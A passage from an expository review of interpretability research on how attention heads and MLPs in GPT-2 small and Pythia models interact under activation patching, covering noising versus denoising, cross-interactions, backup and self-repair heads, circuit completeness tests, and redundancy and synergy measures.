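The second line is the first with every sign reversed, because an output that requires both components to be present (an AND) is lost if either is absent (an OR). *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) proves a matching result for masked inputs: an OR interaction equals minus an AND interaction when the masked and unmasked states are swapped. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses the same swap for language models.

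The rule matters for reading Vaidvanathan and colleagues because they use two measures with different sign conventions. INT has the sign that comes from adding components. Their cross-interaction, xINT, is the loss from patching several components together beyond what smaller groups account for, so for a pair it has the sign that comes from removing components. Two components in an AND relation therefore have a positive INT and a negative xINT. In a real model, adding and removing also differ in more than sign, because the other components are all corrupted when adding and all clean when removing.

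### Distance and curvature

Vaidvanathan and colleagues define a component's bypass as everything in the residual stream except that component's own output. For an attention head, the bypass is the stream from earlier layers plus the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. Patching the head changes its output but not the bypass. Later layers receive only the sum of the two, so whether the head's output and the bypass interact depends on how those layers respond to that sum.

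Suppose that the stream is a single number *z* and the score is *z*². On the corrupted prompt *z* is 1. Moving to the clean prompt adds *m* through the component and *b* through the bypass. Then

INT = (1 + *m* + *b*)² − (1 + *m*)² − (1 + *b*)² + 1 = 2*mb*

The 2 is the second derivative of *z*², which measures how sharply the function curves. If *m* and *b* are both 1, the denoising effect is 3, the noising effect is 5, and INT is 2. If both are 0.1, the effects are 0.21 and 0.23, and INT is 0.02. The interaction falls from two thirds of the denoising effect to about a tenth of it. Making the prompts more alike shrinks both effects, but the interaction shrinks faster because INT contains the product of the two changes.

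The general result has the same form. Let δ<sub>M</sub> be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ<sub>B</sub> the change in the bypass, and Ψ the function that turns the stream into the score. Then

INT = δ<sub>M</sub><sup>T</sup> H̄ δ<sub>B</sub>

|INT| ≤ ‖δ<sub>M</sub>‖ × ‖δ<sub>B</sub>‖ × (greatest curvature of Ψ)

The streams in the four runs form the corners of a parallelogram, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ averaged over that parallelogram. The noising and denoising effects are the changes in Ψ along two opposite edges. These effects differ only if the slope of Ψ in the component's direction changes as the bypass moves, and integrating that change over the parallelogram gives the formula. The proof requires Ψ to be smooth, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues check that the softmax, layer normalisation and smooth activation functions of current transformers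 meet this requirement.

They also tested the effect of distance directly by gradually moving the patched value from clean to corrupted in six heads of GPT-2 small with different functions, while keeping the bypass change fixed. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Its sign depended on the head's function, and was negative for head 9.9, a name mover, and positive for head 8.6, an S-inhibition head.

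INT is exactly zero if the component or its bypass does not change between the prompts. It is also zero if Ψ is additively separable over the range tested, meaning that the score is one function of the component's change plus another function of the bypass's change. The simplest example is an affine Ψ. The range matters for the neuron that outputs only the excess of its input over 1. When two heads each add 0.8 to an input of zero, INT is 0.6. When each adds only 0.4, the neuron never turns on and INT is zero. When other components already hold the input at 1, each head adds 0.8 to the output regardless of the other, and INT is again zero. The neuron is the same in all three cases, but only the first requires both heads to push its input past 1. Wimsatt's straight-line illusion can arise in a circuit study because INT depends on the range tested in this way.

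Ψ includes the choice of score as well as the later layers, so INT depends on that choice too. Suppose a chain has two amplifiers, the first multiplying a signal by 2 and the second by 10, and removing an amplifier means replacing it with a plain wire. A signal of 1 comes out as 20 with both amplifiers, 10 with only the second, 2 with only the first, and 1 with neither, so INT is 20 − 10 − 2 + 1 = 9. INT is zero if the score is the logarithm of the output instead.

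Tracr, a compiler that turns human-written programs into transformer weights, produces networks that nearly satisfy the separability condition by design. It stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Interaction can arise only where one operation combines two values that both differ between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured 129 compiled programs and found that in 99 of them INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input. In the other 30, INT was still zero in nearly half the cases where patching a component changed the output. Researchers use these programs to evaluate circuit-finding methods because the right answer is known in advance, but a method can do well on them without being tested on the interactions that make trained models difficult.

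### Similar prompts hide interactions

If interactions were small everywhere, ranking components by noising or by denoising would give almost the same order. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings over all attention heads with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. In GPT-2 small they found:

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
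|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects | The names swap | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One word changes gender | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects | Unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

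The two rows for indirect objects are the best evidence that the prompt matters, because they use the same model, task and heads. Changing only the replacement names turns near agreement into a loose relation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain the whole table by how similar the prompts are in meaning, but this explanation is less convincing across tasks. The subject-verb and greater-than prompts each change in just one place, yet their correlations are 0.996 and 0.513. The theorem concerns the distance between activations, which can't be judged from the number of changed words.

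Agreement is lower still in larger models on the greater-than task and on indirect objects with unrelated names. The correlation falls to 0.15 for indirect objects in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL. The comparison also includes Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, but the greater-than results exclude Qwen and Llama because they do not produce the end of a year as a single token. Disagreement does not simply increase with size, since the lowest correlation for indirect objects is in GPT-2 medium, not the much larger Llama model.

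The theorem also accounts for an early result that seemed to support premise 2. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the probabilities of a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical ending. Changing "she" to "he" had a total effect close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, so INT was near zero, which they called surprising in a nonlinear model. The separate effects of all the heads also summed to within 11.3 per cent of their joint effect, and they concluded that the heads work mostly independently. But changing one pronoun moves the activations only a little, and almost any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance.

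The standard advice is to use similar prompts, because a narrow change isolates one property. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring and wide ones for confirming a circuit. They also observe that narrow changes make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive. This brings the two methods closer together, which makes each result easier to interpret but hides how the component behaves when more of the model changes.

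### Head by head in the indirect object circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using the corruption with three unrelated names. A selection of heads shows how much the two effects can differ. Ranks are out of 144, from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | INT |
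|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
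| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Premise 2 fails for most of these heads. Giving head 9.9 its clean value moves the logit difference by 2.575 when the rest of the model has processed the corrupted sentence, but by only 0.294 when it has processed the clean one. The effect of head 9.6 changes sign. It pushes the model strongly towards the right name on the corrupted sentence, but removing it from the clean run improves the model's performance. By noising scores alone, head 9.6 would rank among the most harmful heads in the model, although it is one of the three name movers.

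In one of the three patterns Vaidvanathan and colleagues distinguish, name movers and the backup heads that behave like them have a negative INT, meaning they contribute less when the rest of the model is working normally. They call this backup compensation. That phrase suggests that other heads take over the same job, but only experiments on several heads at once can show whether they do.

Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads have a positive INT and a denoising effect near zero. The S-inhibition heads fit this pattern more loosely. These heads are the context-specific mechanisms, and their output only steers the name movers. Restoring one of them on the sentence about Alice and Bob therefore has almost no effect, because that sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for a name mover to copy.

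The two negative name movers show the third pattern, a negative denoising effect with a positive INT. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take this to mean that other heads partly counteract the harm these two cause. The evidence is thin because it comes from two heads, and one of them, head 11.10, has an INT of only +0.021, compared with a denoising effect of −0.849.

Each ranking misses a different part of the circuit. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, so a natural cutoff is the top 26 of each ranking. The top 26 by noising include all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, but noising ranks the four backup heads that most resemble name movers between 15 and 128. Denoising ranks those four between 4 and 12, but its top 26 include only one of the other nine, head 5.5, at rank 19. A researcher who used only one method would publish a plausible circuit that lacked either most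 of the heads that detect the repetition or some of those that can write the answer.

These results depend partly on the corrupted prompt. Swapping the names keeps the repetition, so the test barely measures the effect of the heads that detect it. INT drops sharply, and the two methods' rankings nearly match. Noising then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which it ranks second when the replacement names are unrelated. Close agreement between the methods can therefore mean that both have missed the same heads.

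*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tests ten heads of the same circuit with a different method and reaches a related conclusion. It reports that heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 show almost no effect when ablated singly but contribute in pairs. Both studies find that single-head tests understate head 9.9, but their results differ for head 4.11, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues rank seventh by noising. The difference may come from the replacement values, since one study substitutes averages and the other uses values from a single corrupted prompt.

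### Whether the interaction is an error or a finding

A noising score correctly measures how much worse the model does when a component takes its corrupted value and everything else stays clean. INT is an error only when the score is read as a measure of what flows through that component alone, which is how researchers often read it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues accept that a truly modular description of a component would have to explain and control for interactions, but the only methods guaranteed to do so have to search through combinations of components, which is impossible in large models. Switching to denoising does not help, because the denoising ranking loses the context-specific heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore propose to report INT and use it as a diagnostic.

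They take the idea from epidemiology. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that statisticians are wrong to treat the interaction term as a nuisance, and give two examples. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the damage heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, and the effect is all interaction. High doses of radiation damage the gonads permanently, and infertility follows whether or not the exposure continues, so the effect is all PIE. The distinction matters in practice because ending the exposure after the damage has appeared helps the patient with reflux but not the one exposed to radiation.

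Heads 9.9 and 8.6 differ in much the same way. Head 9.9 can promote "Mary" on a sentence about other people, while head 8.6's effect depends on having the right sentence around it. Neither effect alone reveals this difference, and measuring both takes only one more patched run per head and pair of prompts, which is a good reason to report both. INT adds no information beyond the two effects it is calculated from, so interpreting it requires other evidence. For example, the context-specific heads and the negative name movers both have a positive INT, although the first group helps and the second harms. Ikram and VanderWeele avoid such cases by assuming that no cause ever prevents the outcome, which is plainly false of a model with negative name movers.

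The patterns also have exceptions. Only five of the eight backup heads have the negative INT and larger denoising effect that define backup compensation, and head 9.7 has an INT of +0.181. Vaidvanathan and colleagues relied on functions that Wang and colleagues had already found to interpret the numbers, and they expect INT to be a mixture that is hard to interpret where many components share each function. Averages also hide variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the denoising effect varies by more than its average size, and an average INT of zero could come from large positive and negative values that cancel.

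A large INT is therefore solid evidence that no single number describes the component's importance, but it does not identify which other components are involved. A small INT is much weaker evidence that the component acts independently, because INT depends on the corrupted prompt as well as on the model. The correlation of 0.996 for subject-verb agreement could mean that the heads act almost separately, or that switching from singular to plural is too small a change to reveal their interactions.

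## Backup and dependence among groups of attention heads

Researchers have to change several components at once to find out which other components cause a large INT. These experiments also test premise 3, that a group's effect follows from the effects of its members.

### A term for every subset

Suppose a researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and gives some components their corrupted values. Let L(A) be the loss in the output score when only A is corrupted, L(A, B) the loss when both A and B are, and so on. L(A) is simply A's noising effect. The cross-interaction of a pair is what remains of the joint loss after subtracting the two single losses:

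xINT(A, B) = L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B)

With three components, the pairs may already explain part of the joint loss, so the third-order term subtracts them too:

xINT(A, B, C) = L(A, B, C) − L(A) − L(B) − L(C) − xINT(A, B) − xINT(A, C) − xINT(B, C)

Written in losses alone, this is L(A, B, C) − L(A, B) − L(A, C) − L(B, C) + L(A) + L(B) + L(C). Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the pattern continues for any number of components:

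joint loss = sum of the single noising effects + sum of xINT over every subset of two or more

This equation is an identity that holds for any model, so it explains nothing until someone measures its terms. It is a manageable rule for combining the heads' effects only if nearly all the terms are close to zero, because the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit alone have about 67 million subsets of two or more.

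Removing a group of attention heads can have a large effect even when removing any smaller subset of the group has none. If any one of three heads is enough to produce the answer, the model still produces it after losing one or two of them, so all the single effects and pair terms are zero, but it fails when all three are removed. A researcher who had tested every head and every pair would have wrongly predicted that removing all three has no effect.

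A pair's xINT also equals the change in one component's noising effect when the other is removed. If both components help the model, a negative value means they depend on each other, and a positive value means they back each other up.

### Removing the circuit, the rest, and everything

The expansion works for groups of heads as well as single heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues divided the heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 in the indirect object circuit and the 118 outside it. For each of 1,000 pairs of prompts, they gave each group the values it had on the sentence with three unrelated names.

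| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage on average than ablating the circuit alone (a loss of 3.68 versus 4.75), and the same is true of 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. Ablating only the other heads causes a loss of 1.44, so the two separate losses add up to 6.19, about two thirds more than the loss from ablating every head. The cross-interaction between the two groups is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or −2.52 using unrounded values. In 2024, Shi and colleagues similarly found that removing all of a model's connections had less impact than removing only the circuit's.

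When all 144 heads carry information from a sentence about Alice and Bob, nothing at the final position favours "Mary" over "John", so the logit difference should fall to about zero. The drop of 3.68 fits this, because the intact model's average difference is about 3.56. Ablating only the circuit lowers the difference further, to about −1, which favours "John".

The heads outside the circuit must therefore be pushing towards "John" once the circuit is ablated. Ablating these 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so they harm. Whether they help or harm therefore depends on what the 26 heads in the circuit are doing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues do not explain the reversal. One possible explanation is that "John" occurs twice in the sentence, and heads that copy names tend to copy the more frequent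 one when they get no signal from the S-inhibition heads.

### Backup heads and the completeness test

Wang and colleagues came across this kind of dependence when they checked whether they had missed any name movers. Most types of head in the circuit had several copies, so they suspected there might be more name movers and knocked out the three they knew of together. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

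They then repeated their search for heads that directly affect the output, with the name movers removed. Heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers had a less negative effect, and the effect of one of them, head 10.7, had even become positive. Among heads not already in another group, they chose the eight whose effect exceeded 2 per cent, a threshold they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

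Philosophers of causation call this situation preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle otherwise, so Suzy's throw seems to have made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, her throw does make a difference. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to GPT-2 small. Under ordinary noising, the name movers as a group have an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, so the backups look like the main mechanism. When the score averages over runs that hold various later heads at their clean values, so that those heads can't respond, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Both pairs of numbers are correct, but the first measures what the model loses without each group, while the second is closer to what each group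 contributes when the model is working normally.

A circuit can pass the faithfulness test and still leave out all its backups. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only one of them is missing half the mechanism. The completeness test is meant to catch this. To state it exactly, let F be the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the whole model. Then for every subset K of the circuit,

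|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

In the imaginary model, suppose C is the first circuit and K is all of C. Removing K leaves nothing of C, but M still answers correctly using the second circuit. The gap is therefore large, and C fails the test.

In the definition of completeness, the gap inside the bars is the effect of ablating everything outside the circuit when K is already missing. By the expansion, this equals the effect of the same ablation with K present, plus the cross-interaction between K and everything outside the circuit. A faithful circuit is therefore complete only if nothing outside it interacts strongly with any part of it.

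The actual circuit failed only in the worst-case search, where the gap was 3.09. The circuit's ordinary gap was only 0.46, so at least 2.63 of the worst-case gap must be cross-interaction with components outside the circuit. The knockout by Vaidvanathan and colleagues amounts to another completeness test, in which K is the entire circuit and the replacement values are different. It gives a gap of 1.08.

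Adding the backups still improved the circuit. The cruder 13-head version, which has no backup or negative name movers, failed the tests on random sets and whole groups of heads, while the full circuit passed them. The two circuits did about equally badly against the worst-case search. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that searching for heads whose effect grows after others are removed finds the known backups and closes much of the gap.

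### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the rest learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner plays. They then replaced the output of one attention layer with values from other prompts and measured how much every later layer contributed to the original answer.

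A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it might still contribute in models that use it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network and so reward robustness.

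These experiments removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads on ordinary training text, in several families of models. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much the logit fell when the head was removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was rarely complete and varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

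Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from backup heads. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, and the normalisation then scales up what is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 per cent of self-repair to this rescaling, and they doubt that the rest has a single explanation.

Later measurements suggest that self-repair also depends on the size of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the indirect object task in six Pythia models, which were trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they removed enough of the heads that copy the right name to take away about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the experiment with the heads that respond to the removal held at their normal values.

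| Parameters | Contribution removed | Actual loss | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

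The three smaller models improve slightly, while the three larger ones lose more than half of what the missing heads contributed. Much of the difference comes from heads that lower the logit of a name the model already favours, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. In the smallest model, these heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final score. Without the copying heads, there is less to suppress, so the model regains most of that 1.1. In the largest model, the suppression is only 0.2, so the model can regain little.

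In the 12-billion-parameter model, preventing the backup heads from responding raises the loss by 0.30, even though the net change in what the remaining attention heads write to the output is only 0.07. In the largest model, 34 heads account for 90 per cent of the positive response, compared with one head in the 1-billion-parameter model. The table therefore does not support the conclusion that larger models have fewer interactions and are simpler to explain. Gupta and colleagues suggest that many of the heads' responses may cancel, but they have not yet tested this. If the responses do cancel, the larger model has more interactions to describe, and the total effect reveals less about them.

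### Whether a backup switches on

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that the components that seem to take over for a missing one were working against it all along, rather than standing idle until something failed, as the word "backup" suggests.

The paper's main experiments use models that judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry about half of the signal for the answer. Instead of deleting such a neuron, the experimenters turned its signal down in steps, from a dose of 1 (its normal value) through 0 (halfway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). They measured how much each of 81 later neurons and similar units contributed at every step. A unit that switches on in an emergency should stay level for a while and then rise. A unit with a fixed link to the neuron should follow a straight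 line:

contribution = baseline + γ × dose

Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these had a negative slope, which the paper calls counterweights. Counterweights contribute least when the neuron is at full strength, often opposing the answer, and they oppose it less as the signal fades. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten indirect object heads that the method could reach followed the same kind of line, and all seven were counterweights.

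If this holds generally, much of self-repair can be described by one fixed number per pair of components, which is about as simple as an interaction can be. However, although the response is smooth across the intermediate doses, other smooth curves might fit equally well, and the response levels off beyond −1. The pairs are also not fully independent, because in models with two main neurons, turning both down a little moved the later units by more than the sum of the separate effects.

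Related behaviour also occurs in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two point in partly opposite directions for most of the first two thirds of the network, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 is exactly opposite). When they doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed that output, the next layer sometimes pushed in its direction, which would look like repair in an ablation study. But they did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads that Wang and colleagues discovered there.

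### Pairs of heads in the indirect object circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues then measured xINT between particular heads and groups in GPT-2 small, starting with the S-inhibition heads because the circuit diagram gives a clear prediction for them. According to the diagram, these heads receive their information from the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, so removing an S-inhibition head and an upstream head together should do less damage than the two separate removals combined. All 36 pairings of the four S-inhibition heads with the nine upstream heads have a negative xINT, from −0.004 to −0.503.

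The strongest of these links is between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. Removing head 8.6 alone lowers performance by 1.214, and removing head 5.5 alone lowers it by 1.082. If their effects were independent, removing both would lower it by 2.296, but the actual drop is 1.793. Once head 5.5 is gone, removing head 8.6 therefore lowers performance by only 0.711 instead of 1.214.

The backup heads are more surprising. If the four that resemble name movers act as substitutes for them, these four should have larger effects when all three name movers are missing.

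| Backup head | Behaviour | Effect with name movers | Effect without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| 11.2 | Copies the first "John" | −0.36 | +0.24 |

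Three of the four name-mover-like heads barely respond, with changes of at most 0.02. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 respond most, though nobody would have picked them from their behaviour in the intact model. These results do not quite contradict Wang and colleagues, who measured each head's direct effect on the output and replaced outputs with averages, whereas these figures include effects through later heads. But they mean that a negative INT, which all four heads have, is poor evidence that a head is a backup.

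Negative name mover 10.7, which is outside the backup group, responds most to the removal of the name movers. Removing it from the intact model improves the logit difference by 1.25, but removing it once the name movers are gone worsens the logit difference by 0.27. This change of about 1.5 is larger than those of all the backup heads combined. A good part of what looked like backup in GPT-2 small therefore seems to come from a head that stops suppressing the answer, much as in the smaller Pythia models.

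The negative name movers, which lower the right answer's score, also depend on the S-inhibition heads. Removing head 8.6 roughly halves the harm each one does, from 1.25 to 0.62 for head 10.7 and from 0.83 to 0.41 for head 11.10. All eight pairs of this kind have a positive xINT because a harmful effect has shrunk. Backup produces the same sign, so someone who did not know that the negative name movers are harmful would mistake this dependence for backup.

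Heads 10.2 and 11.9 nearly provide the counterexample that would falsify premise 3. Their single noising effects, 0.052 and 0.045, differ by less than the margin of error. When each head is grouped with the three name movers, the two groups therefore have matching single noising effects. Yet the interaction adds 0.26 to the joint loss of the group with head 10.2 and only 0.07 to that of the group with head 11.9, so single noising effects are not enough to predict joint losses. Adding the denoising effects does not help much, because head 9.0 has single effects similar to those of head 10.2 but no backup response.

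The sum of heads' individual effects can also be close to their joint effect even when the heads interact strongly. The individual noising effects of the circuit's 26 heads add up to 5.66, 19 per cent more than the loss of 4.75 from ablating them together. The sum is this close only because large interactions of opposite sign offset each other. The 36 pairs of S-inhibition and upstream heads alone contribute about −3.5 to the expansion, and the eight pairs with negative name movers contribute about +2.6. These interactions might not balance in the same way for a different group of heads or a different prompt.

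### Named interactions as part of the circuit

These results don't by themselves refute a circuit account. A circuit diagram includes connections as well as components, and each connection is a claim that one component depends on another. The 36 negative pairs are the published diagram's connections, detected by a different measurement. If the values for those pairs had been zero, that would have been evidence against the diagram.

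Measuring interactions between components can also correct a circuit diagram. In the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues had described the early MLP blocks of GPT-2 small as mostly a chain, each relying on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 did not rely on MLP 1. In a chain, removing two blocks lowers performance by less than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this for most pairs, but not for MLPs 1 and 2. Removing MLP 1 lowers performance by 0.374, removing MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, and removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. MLP 2 also overlaps with MLP 3. The revised account, a chain in which MLP 2 partly compensates for the loss of MLP 1 or MLP 3, still fits in one sentence.

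Sometimes a better choice of parts makes most of the interaction disappear. When Wang and colleagues reversed the S-inhibition heads' position and name signals, the resulting logit differences were close to a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when it refers to an unrelated name. The average error is 7 per cent of the model's normal score. Individual heads in this circuit interact strongly, but the effects of the two signals they carry are nearly additive. Wimsatt's advice about choosing parts would lead one to hope for this result, although it is a single example with only six combinations.

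One objection is that all of these successes relied on already knowing what the heads do. Wang and colleagues found the backups because they had identified the name movers and thought to remove them together. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could distinguish backups from heads whose harmful effect had weakened because someone had already labelled the negative name movers. They present their measurements as a guide for combinatorial searches, not a replacement for them. In the largest Pythia model, where 34 heads share the response, such labels would be much harder to assign.

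The clearest case of an unexplained interaction is the one between the circuit and the heads outside it. Its value, −2.52, is about 70 per cent as large as the model's total preference for the right name. That single figure covers 118 outside heads, most of which have no known role in the task. A circuit account can include an interaction when someone can say which components take part and why. In GPT-2 small, researchers have done that for most of the strong links they looked for inside the circuit, but not for the larger interaction between the circuit and the rest of the model.

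## Redundancy and synergy: why one interaction number can mislead

When the joint effect of two components differs from the sum of their separate effects, researchers often infer how the components are related from the sign of the difference. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a circuit study of a transformer that classifies jets of particles, treats a negative difference as redundancy between two heads and a difference near zero as independence. Removing both heads of one pair lowers the score by 0.732, while the two separate losses add up to 2.244, so removing both does less damage than removing one does on average. These numbers do not fit redundancy in the sense of backup, where removing both heads lowers the score by more than the two separate losses combined.

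Reading a value near zero as independence is also unsafe, because two relations of opposite sign can cancel.

### Three kinds of contribution

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, distinguish three ways two inputs can provide information about an output. Unique information is available from only one of the inputs, redundant information from either, and synergistic information only from both together. They measure all three in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the result of a fair coin toss.

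In the examples below, every bit is random. The interaction is what both inputs provide together minus the sum of what each provides alone, so its sign is the one you get by adding components.

| Output | Each input alone | Both inputs | Interaction | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bit that both inputs contain | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND of the inputs | 0.311 | 0.811 | +0.189 | 0 to 0.311 | 0.189 to 0.5 |
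| XOR of the inputs (1 if they differ) | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two unrelated inputs, side by side | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bit that both inputs contain, and the XOR of two other bits, one from each | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows show the cancellation. In one, each input independently provides a different bit. In the other, both inputs provide the same bit, and a second bit is available only from the two combined. In both cases, each input alone provides one bit and the two together provide two, so neither these amounts nor the single interaction number can distinguish the cases.

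The AND gate has a range because researchers disagree about what counts as redundant. A 0 in either input makes the output 0, so *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) counts some of the information as redundant even though the inputs are independent. Other measures count none. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, consider both extremes defensible because the amounts in the table do not determine whether the 0.311 bits from each input are the same information. Those amounts show only that the synergy is at least 0.189 bits, assuming no part of the decomposition can be negative.

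### Three-way parity

With three inputs, the effects of each input and each pair can all be zero even though the three inputs together determine the output. The standard example is three-way parity (XOR), whose output is 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1.

The inputs 1, 0 and 0 give the output 1. We can measure what each input contributes by keeping some inputs at these values and setting the rest by fair coin tosses.

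| Inputs kept | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| Any one | 1/2 |
| Any two | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 |

As long as one input is random, it makes the output 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever the other two are. The effects follow by subtraction:

one input: 1/2 − 1/2 = 0

two inputs, beyond their single effects: 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 0

three inputs, beyond all smaller groups: 1 − 3 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2

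For inputs whose parity is 0, the last effect is −1/2.

The zeros depend on using random replacements. Suppose the clean prompt sets all three inputs to 1 and a single corrupted prompt sets them all to 0. Corrupting any one input then changes the output from 1 to 0, so each input has a noising effect of 1. Averaging over many replacements gives a more general result than using one corrupted prompt, but in this case it hides the inputs' effects.

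### Shapley-type interaction indices

Many interaction scores extend the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, explain the Shapley value as a random process. Players join an empty team one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the change in winnings when it joins. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. The players are usually a model's inputs, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that they can also be neurons.

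To score a pair, researchers measure its interaction in some context, meaning a set T of other players already present:

interaction of *i* and *j* = F(T, *i*, *j*) − F(T, *i*) − F(T, *j*) + F(T)

They then average over contexts. The indices differ in how they weight them:

- The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as a single player and uses whichever players come before it in a random order.
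- The Shapley-Taylor index keeps the two separate and uses the players that come before both. It also requires the scores of all individuals and groups to add up to the total change in F.
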